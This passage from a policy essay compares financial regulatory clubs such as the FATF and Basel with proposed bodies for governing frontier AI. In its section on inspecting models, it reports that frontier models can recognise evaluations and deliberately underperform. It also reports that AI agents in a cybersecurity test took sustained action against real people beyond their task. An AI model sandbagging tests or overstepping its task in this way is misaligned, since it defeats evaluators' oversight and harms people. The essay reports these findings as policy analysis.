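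Governments also use the channels for fighting financial crime to pursue critics abroad. Poland and Lithuania gave Belarus details of bank accounts held by Ales Bialiatski, a human rights campaigner who later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Belarus used the details to bring tax charges against him in 2011, and Poland and Lithuania apologised. Russia and Turkey put opponents on national terrorism lists, which commercial databases copy. A bank in London may then close a dissident's account because screening software shows a link to terrorism.

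Reimer's evidence comes from a survey of civil society groups and interviews with 17 experts, so it shows that the abuse happens but not how often. Some of these governments would have restricted their critics even without the FATF, and the Slovak and Hungarian measures used the standards mainly as a pretext. The FATF is harder to defend over the abuse of information channels, because it requires countries to share financial intelligence quickly and officials tend to assume that a foreign request is honest.

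In 2016 the FATF dropped a statement that charities were particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse. In 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 to require focused, proportionate measures that do not unduly disrupt legitimate charitable work. Assessors can now mark a country down for restricting charities too much. A separate procedure lets the FATF examine the unintended consequences of its standards in grey-listed countries, but charities can start it only with the support of the World Bank, the IMF, or a member of the FATF or a regional body.

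An institution fails Buchanan and Keohane's human rights test if it persists in serious injustice. The FATF's revisions suggest that it is not indifferent to governments persecuting charities. Its claim to legitimacy now depends on whether assessors actually lower those governments' ratings, even when the governments are good at catching money launderers.

### Whether a universal body would have done worse

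The effectiveness defence holds that a body open to every country would have written weaker rules or written them later. Maslen cites the argument that equal votes for all could lead to a "watering down" of the FATF standards. Scharpf gives a general reason to expect this, which is that seeking consensus among people with conflicting interests can block any effective solution.

The history of terrorist financing only partly supports the defence. In December 1999, the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopted a convention requiring countries to criminalise terrorist financing, almost two years before the FATF issued its first recommendations on the subject. But only four states had ratified the convention by 11 September 2001. Most had joined by 2009, yet the surge in strong laws that Morse documented came only after the FATF began its current listings. The FATF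 was much better than the UN at getting governments to apply the rule.

That is evidence for enforcement rather than for closed membership, since the UN convention had neither regular peer reviews nor a grey list. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would need to compare an open body and a closed one with similar powers. The OECD's rebuilt Global Forum is the closest case to an open body of this kind, but it inherited its standard and had American pressure behind it, so it shows only that non-members can help judge compliance without undermining the process.

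The Basel Committee's enlargement allows a rough test of whether more members mean slower agreement.

| Agreement | Jurisdictions on the Committee | First proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 12 | December 1987 | July 1988 |
| Basel II | 12, later 13 | June 1999 | June 2004 |
| Basel III, first package | 27 | December 2009 | December 2010 |
| Basel III, final package | 28 | December 2014 | December 2017 |

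The Basel Committee took five years to agree on Basel II when it had few members, but only one year to agree on stricter rules after it expanded. The crisis explains much of that speed. The final package of reforms took longer, mainly because Americans and Europeans disagreed about banks' own risk models, and both had been members from the start. Doubling the membership therefore did no obvious harm, although expanding it from 28 jurisdictions to 190 might be harmful.

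A defence based on results also needs evidence of results. For her doctoral research, the analyst behind Insight Threat Intel compared countries' terrorism levels with whether the FATF had listed them three years earlier. In seven of eight statistical models, listed countries still had rising levels of terrorism. She calls the findings preliminary, and the FATF may list countries where terrorism is already getting worse, but the findings still do not support the defence. Researchers have not shown that money laundering falls either. Reductions in terrorism and laundering would best justify imposing rules on countries that have no vote, but so far the FATF can point only to new laws and more convictions.

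### Reforms and what they would cost

Several reforms would have few drawbacks. Maslen describes a proposal for an ombuds office to investigate complaints against the FATF. The FATF could also publish its reasons for each listing decision, which would let outsiders check whether it treats similar countries alike. Delegates might speak less frankly if they expected publication, but the FATF could give its reasons without recording who said what.

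Letting charities trigger a review of unintended consequences would take staff time and might delay some action plans. Reimer also wants financial intelligence units to adopt common criteria for spotting politically motivated requests. Checking requests against these criteria would slow some investigations at first, but Reimer expects honest requests to move faster once officials trust the system. The Basel Committee could update its simplified method for small banking systems without weakening any rule for large international banks.

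Holding members to the same standard would be harder. The FATF could re-rate any country within a year after it repeals a law that had earned it a better rating. This would make the ratings more accurate and probably strengthen the FATF's case when it asks small states to change their laws. But it might anger the United States, whose banks and regulators supply much of the pressure behind the FATF's lists.

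Giving non-members votes could make the FATF's standards harder to adopt or enforce. A UN panel on financial integrity proposed in 2021 that countries without a seat be represented in the FATF through constituencies, much as countries share directors at the IMF. If each of the nine regional bodies received one vote under the present consensus rule, the FATF would have nine more potential vetoes. Adopting standards by a large majority, say three quarters, would avoid this, but the United States could then be outvoted, and a rule it opposed would have little force. A smaller step would be to let the regional bodies vote on standards but leave listing decisions as they are. Non-members would gain a say in the rules they have to follow, and the FATF would keep the means of enforcing them, provided that its largest members accepted sometimes being outvoted.

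## What lets a club bind outsiders, and whether frontier AI has it

Some financial clubs have had much more power over outsiders than others. The Basel capital rules, the FATF's lists and the OECD's 2000 list of tax havens suggest six conditions that help a club bind countries and firms that did not write its rules.

| Condition | Basel capital rules | FATF lists | OECD list of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
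| Outsiders need something the members control | Partly: some banks want offices in New York or London | Yes: dollar payments | Yes: customers and investors from member countries |
| Outsiders cannot easily get it elsewhere | Yes, for those banks | Yes: Europe's substitute for Iran failed | Mostly |
| The club can check compliance at a tolerable cost | Partly: ratios are public, hidden losses are not | Partly: laws are easier to check than results | Partly: tax laws are public, secret accounts are not |
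| Private firms face penalties for serving violators | Rarely | Yes: American fines on banks | No |
| Members agree on a minimum rule | Yes in 1988, more slowly since | Yes | No: two abstained and Washington changed its mind |
| The main rivals are inside | Yes: Japan from the start, China since 2009 | Mostly: Russia is suspended | Partly: Switzerland was inside but opposed, Singapore was outside |

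The OECD's campaign met the fewest of the six conditions and succeeded only after 2009, once it had American support and foreign banks faced penalties. Three cases cannot show which conditions are necessary, especially because some of them changed together.

No club yet has comparable power over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If the United States, the EU and a few allies agreed that developers must test such models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, the outsiders would mostly be countries that buy AI, but they would also include China, which builds its own.

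### Chips and cloud computing

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip this year has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so the chips Huawei makes will provide roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because American export controls stop China from importing the machines that print the densest chips.

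A developer without chips can rent them in someone else's data centre. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule in November to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting chips in third countries. American chips therefore provide strong leverage over anyone who wants to train a frontier model.

However, China is reducing its dependence on US chips, and the US controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). These figures count chips rather than computing power, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia still dominates frontier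 training. But in June the delivery company Meituan finished training a large model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to 정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, a Korean news report. The same report quotes the founder of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, who named the shortage of computing power as the biggest constraint on its latest model.

Cutting off access to American chips also weakens the threat of doing so, because it pushes buyers toward other suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reported that shares in Chinese chip suppliers rose after the November rule because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. European banks avoided INSTEX because they had American business to lose, but a Chinese developer that already cannot buy Nvidia's chips has no such supply to lose by buying Huawei's. Huawei is also exploring markets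 such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), though it probably has few chips to spare while they are scarce in China.

### Substitutes for the leading models

A country that only wants to use AI needs access to a model. American developers sell access to their best models over the internet and can cut off a customer much as a correspondent bank can close an account. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough chips can then run and modify a copy, and the developer cannot take it back.

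These open-weight models are close substitutes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, and an average score can hide a larger gap on particular tasks.

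For many users, the gap between open and frontier models hardly matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that the best open models could already do many of the coding and other tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A government that lost access to American models would be left with models a few months behind, whereas a small country that loses its last correspondent bank may be unable to pay for imports.

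The substitute depends on American chips, though. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal to use chips in Indonesia. American developers are also trying to stop distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated in October that stopping distillation completely could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models to nine months, from between three and six.

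Even nine months would be a short delay for a country that wanted to avoid a club's rules. The club would also have to restrain its members' companies, because if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, an outsider could still use Ergo.

### Entry to the European market

The EU has leverage that does not depend on chips. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

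Like the American entry law of 1991, these powers put pressure on any developer with many European customers, wherever it is based, but a company that sells mostly in China can avoid them by staying out of the European market. The powers also apply mainly to products. Developers often use their most capable models internally before release, and Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that tools never meant for sale remain largely outside any formal regime.

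### Inspecting a bank and inspecting a model

A bank supervisor starts with a ledger that lists every loan, from which the capital ratio can be calculated. The ledger may be false, as in the cases of mock compliance, but a supervisor who doubts it can pick 50 loans and check whether the borrowers are paying, and checking does not change the loans.

An inspector can count an AI developer's chips, check its electricity bills and ask which tests it ran, but none of this establishes how the model will behave. The weights are of little help because nobody can yet read them as an auditor reads a ledger, so the inspector has to give the model tasks and watch what it does.

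Testing a model on a sample of tasks can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An inspector who sets it 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, and needs about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. That is expensive but feasible, provided that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. It may not, because Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform on it. If a model underperforms whenever it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind will not reveal what it can do.

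The British government's AI Security Institute finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Outside inspectors also often get less access to a model than the developer's own testers do, so a government may have to rely on the company it is checking.

Testing AI systems can itself cause harm, and bank audits carry no comparable risk. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

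A club could much more easily check whether a developer had followed a procedure than whether its model was safe. The FATF also finds it easier to check whether a country has passed the required laws than whether they work, but it can at least look at convictions and confiscated money. A developer could run every required test, report good scores honestly and still release a dangerous model.

### Cloud providers and chip sellers as enforcers

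The November rule makes chip sellers and data centres responsible for their customers, much as correspondent banks are for theirs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone in the world who exports or passes on advanced chips needs an American licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips by published speed, far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. The rule still applies after the chips are sold, so a data centre that bought them for local customers may need a licence before it rents them to a Chinese company.

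Chip sellers and cloud providers see less of what their customers do than a correspondent bank, which can check the names and the amount on every payment. A chip seller deals with the buyer only at the sale. A cloud provider knows who pays for its computers but may not know what they are computing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that identity checks suit large customers who book computers for long training runs, and are harder to apply to a stream of small automated requests to a finished model. Reading those requests would also intrude on users' privacy.

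Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor or control deployed AI, 15 of which rely on technology that companies already sell. Those 15 work when the model's operator cooperates, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state.

Private enforcers may also go further than governments ask, as correspondent banks have done. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, although American policy still allowed sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chair spoke of national security changing the company's market. But Nvidia gave no specific reason for the halt, and Parekh notes that Beijing had been blocking imports of its chips, so the company may not have stopped out of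 excessive caution.

Here too, honest firms in third countries bear some of the burden. The rule added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would reach unauthorised users. Qualifying American companies there are exempt, so a Malaysian cloud provider may have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same country does not need.

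### Agreement among members, and the rival outside

The Basel Committee could settle on 8% because its members already measured capital and loans in money. AI regulators have no comparable measure. The closest is the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 American order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26, but the next administration revoked it. Both thresholds leave out the computing a model does when it answers, which can also make it more capable. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 operations to train into a model, but only 10^24 if the model does more computing each time it answers.

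The two largest potential members also want different things. The EU has binding rules, while the US government has moved towards deregulation and narrowed the work of its AI testing centre, according to Mehta. By contrast, in 1987 Britain and the United States both wanted banks to hold more capital and had to agree only on how to measure it.

China's absence is the bigger gap. Japan, the main rival in banking, had a seat on the Basel Committee and won concessions there. China's commerce ministry has instead denounced the November rule as interference in normal trade, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

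The American controls also give Chinese developers no reason to adopt a safety standard. A country can leave the grey list by finishing its action plan, but a Chinese company that passed every safety test would still face the chip controls, because they depend on where it is based. In January 2026, however, the United States began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell China one older type of chip, subject to security conditions. These reviews could also cover how the buyer tests its models.

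### What one violator can do, and how fast rules age

The FATF can succeed without universal compliance. If 19 of 20 financial centres apply its rules properly, criminals have fewer places to hide money, and the twentieth can handle only a limited amount. But a single developer that released a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon could do worldwide harm, because anyone could copy the model. If 20 developers could build such a model and each independently had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be only 36%. With three developers, it would be 86%. A club therefore has more to gain from keeping the number of capable developers small than from raising average compliance.

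Partial compliance could still give defenders more time. If members' developers discover a dangerous ability several months before outsiders can reproduce it, governments and companies can use those months to repair software or prepare other defences. This head start helps more against hacking than against threats that take years to prepare for.

The standards could also go out of date within months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score, far less time than a FATF evaluation takes. Mehta argues that AI safeguards should respond over weeks to a few quarters, rather than the several years banking regulators are used to. National laws could keep up by referring to a list of tests that the club updates, as British law refers to the FATF's web page. But non-members would then be accepting rules that nobody had yet written, which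 would make the objections to the clubs' legitimacy harder to answer.

### The case for copying the method, and the case against

The best argument for copying the financial clubs is that control over AI is more concentrated than control over money. The FATF needs the cooperation of banks and police almost everywhere, while a frontier AI club would need to watch only the few places with enough chips to train a leading model. Most of those chips come from one American company. The November rule took effect on the day the government published it, with no treaty and no vote. Most countries have no frontier developer to protect and want chips, cloud services and customers in rich markets, so they would lose little by accepting a safety rule in exchange.

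The best argument against applying this method to frontier AI is that it binds only those who depend on the club, and the greatest danger may come from developers who depend on it least. Pressure on Malaysia can stop a data centre from renting chips to a Chinese developer, but it cannot make that developer test its models or stop it from training them on Chinese chips and giving them away. Banking could tolerate a few holdouts, and a supervisor could usually find the bad loans eventually. In AI, even a few holdouts are intolerable if anyone can copy their models, and a supervisor cannot usually find a capability that a model hides.

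A frontier AI club could probably bind outsiders almost everywhere except China. The United States and its allies could probably decide who hosts large amounts of computing power for the rest of this decade, as long as Chinese chips remain years behind. That would slow the spread of dangerous models but would not bind the developers most likely to catch up. To bind them, the club would probably need a bargain like the one with Japan, in which the rival gets a seat and something it wants. An obvious offer is better access to chips in return for properly tested models, but members would first need a reliable way to check the tests.

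## Proposals for AI standards bodies built on financial models

Several proposals for frontier AI standards borrow from financial regulation. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed an International AI Organization based partly on the FATF. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of American brokers. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry body. Governments are also discussing common principles through the G20 and the United Nations (UN), but so far have no way to enforce them.

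| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who has to follow them | What an outsider loses by refusing | How outsiders gain a voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | A new body, with national regulators | Certified countries, which regulate their own developers | Chips and access to certified countries' markets | Board seats for countries without frontier developers |
| Hassabis's American body | Its board and staff, working with federal agencies | Developers that want to release frontier models in the United States | The American market, once tests are compulsory | Board seats for independent experts and open-source developers, none reserved for foreign governments |
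| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Leading American developers | Companies that take part | Nothing specified | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Governments that agree to it | Nothing specified | Undecided for countries outside the G20 |
| UN dialogue | Nobody: it is a forum for discussion | Nobody | Nothing | A seat for every UN member |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

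*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them. Each country would write the standards into its own law and supervise its own developers. The organisation would check both the law and the national regulator's ability to enforce it.

In one version, a country would have to license the training of large models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The suggested thresholds are 10^24 training operations for a model (a tenth of the EU's figure) and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. A data centre that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its own licence.

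Certified countries would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and AI models to those countries. Trager and colleagues think these limits could comply with world trade law if they reduced the danger and no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

The plan takes several features from the FATF. The proposed organisation would judge countries rather than companies, and it would probably assess results as well as laws, much as the FATF does with its 11 outcomes. But the FATF treats a country as in good standing unless it puts that country on a list, whereas this organisation would treat every country as an outsider until the country earned a certificate. That would put much more pressure on countries that had done nothing wrong but had not yet been able to write the laws.

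The stronger version of the plan would also make enforcement harder to avoid. Governments are often reluctant to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because they lose trade by doing so while everyone shares the benefit. Under this version, a country has to write the trade limits into its own law to be certified, so a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. But fewer governments might sign up at the start, and if one large market left, others might follow.

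The import ban would be difficult to apply because a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a shoe. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on selling the model itself would be more practical but would put less pressure on the rest of the country's economy.

Trager and colleagues would give non-members more influence than they have in the FATF. Their proposed board would include countries with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society groups. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would admit rising powers automatically, whereas the Basel Committee did not invite Brazil and China to join until 2009.

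As evidence that the approach can work, Trager and colleagues cite a rise in the share of countries complying with the FATF Recommendations, from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This rise mostly shows that countries adopted laws, and Trager and colleagues concede that trends in laundering are hard to measure. They also cite aviation, where accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Accident counts are a better measure of results, but aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years.

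### An American body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the United States act first. A new standards body, funded mostly by industry, would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber and biological abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before release in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt.

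FINRA has power because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. It can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An AI body would need similar legal backing to make its tests compulsory. Fortune (2026) points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stronger body, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

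A national industry body regulates companies, while each member of an intergovernmental club promises to regulate the companies in its own country. The difference matters most for business with no connection to the United States. Basel I covered a Japanese bank's loans in Osaka, but under Hassabis's plan a Japanese developer that served only Japanese customers could ignore the American tests.

Access to the American market could still spread the tests abroad. A foreign developer with many American customers would probably train one model that passed and sell it everywhere, because training a second would be expensive. Other governments might accept the American results to avoid paying for their own tests.

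But Hassabis's tests would give those governments little reason to change their laws, because the tests would cover only the model. The 1991 American law on foreign banks' entry, by contrast, takes account of a bank's supervision at home. The United States could instead copy its own aviation rules. The FAA assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar all of a country's airlines if it does not.

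### The companies' own plan

In July the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had drafted an order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but that the order had stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news report by 李, attributes the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

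The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies began planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself, which the US Commerce Department's AI centre already does. They did not expect it to cover Meta or many open-source developers at first.

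Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers either. Without a law behind it, the authority would be less like FINRA than the Wolfsberg Group, whose questionnaires banks use because they are convenient. It could gain some power if large customers or insurers insisted on models that an accredited auditor had checked.

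On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them at the announcement. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that the accord leaves the companies to police themselves and carries no penalties. The accord therefore lacks the compulsory test that Hassabis's plan would need to influence developers abroad.

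### The G20, the G7 and the United Nations

Britain wants governments to agree on principles first, through a Manchester Compact on AI that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would commit countries to four aims. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement mentions no penalty for a country that refuses.

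Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. His government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking agreement first gives Britain less leverage than it had over bank capital in 1987, when it already had a joint proposal with the United States.

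Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a better forum for this purpose than the G7, but a text both would sign might require very little.

The G7 could move faster without China. In 2023 its members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process, and the OECD now collects developers' reports on how they follow it. The FATF is an obvious model for something stronger, because the G7 created it quickly once France and the United States backed the idea. To follow it, the G7 would have to add peer reviews of countries and some consequence for failing them.

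The UN offers the most inclusive alternative. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. China supports the UN as the main forum and wants developing countries to have more say. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. This position suits China because American export controls shut it out, but many developing countries have their own reasons to object to rules they did not help write. The UN effort lacks the support of the United States, the country with the most leverage, which told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

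### Fears of capture and fears of delay

Critics of the industry plans fear that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly addresses this concern, since most start-ups would face no tests. But a smaller company would have to start paying for compliance just as its models became good enough to compete with the leaders.

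The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the credit rating system before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid for the ratings. FINRA limits this risk by giving public representatives more board seats than industry, though public representatives can also have conflicts of interest. The article proposes that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining what counts as safe, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that without guaranteed access, an evaluator can examine only what a developer lets it see, and that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

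Others worry more that universal talks would take too long. Trager and colleagues reject referring violations to the UN Security Council, because its decisions are highly political and AI is developing too fast to wait for them. They expect a small group of allied countries to agree sooner, but warn that other countries would then see the standards as less legitimate and be less likely to comply. As a compromise, they propose starting with a small group while seeking a wider agreement.

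Large negotiations can be quick. In late 1944, 52 governments took little more than a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. But the major powers had similar interests in aviation, whereas in AI some governments may hope to learn their rivals' secrets through inspections. Such conflicting interests would also slow a small club if its members included both the United States and China.

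### A developer that refuses to be tested

Suppose a country outside the International AI Organization hosts a developer with 20,000 advanced chips. The developer trains a model that would need a licence under the organisation's standards. It refuses to let any outsider evaluate the model, and no local law requires outside evaluation.

The country would have no certificate, so certified countries would stop selling it chips, and their data centres could not rent computing power to the unlicensed developer. The organisation would not punish the developer directly. But the developer's 20,000 chips would keep working, so the export limits would do more to delay its next model than to stop the current one.

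Import limits could create pressure from other local businesses. Suppose the developer earns $200 million a year in certified countries, while local manufacturers sell those countries $5 billion of goods designed with its model. The developer might accept its own loss, but the manufacturers have 25 times as much at stake. They could switch to a model trained in a certified country. If the export limits prevented them from buying one, they would have good reason to lobby their government, as remittance companies in the Philippines did over the FATF's list. This pressure depends on whether customs officers can find out which model a manufacturer used.

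If the government gave in, it could pass a licensing law and apply for a certificate. A small country might have nobody able to evaluate a frontier model, so Trager and colleagues would let it ask the organisation to monitor the developer on its behalf. The government would still have to impose any penalties itself.

The developer could reasonably object that its secrets might leak. The plan normally protects secrets by leaving inspections to the developer's own government, but a country that uses the monitoring service gives up much of that protection. The organisation could limit how many staff have access and punish leaks, though a developer with foreign rivals might still refuse.

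The developer could also publish the model's weights before the government acted, and a grace period as long as the FATF's, normally a year, would give it plenty of time to do so. Certified countries could then punish the host country, but nobody could withdraw the model.

Hassabis's plan would put less pressure on the host country. A developer with $50 million in US sales would lose them once the tests became compulsory, but the manufacturers would lose nothing, so the government would have little reason to intervene.

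Under either plan, the host country's choice would depend heavily on China. If China stayed outside and offered the country chips and a market for its goods, the government could let the developer refuse and still have a supplier and a buyer. If China took part, the country would have few other places to buy advanced chips.
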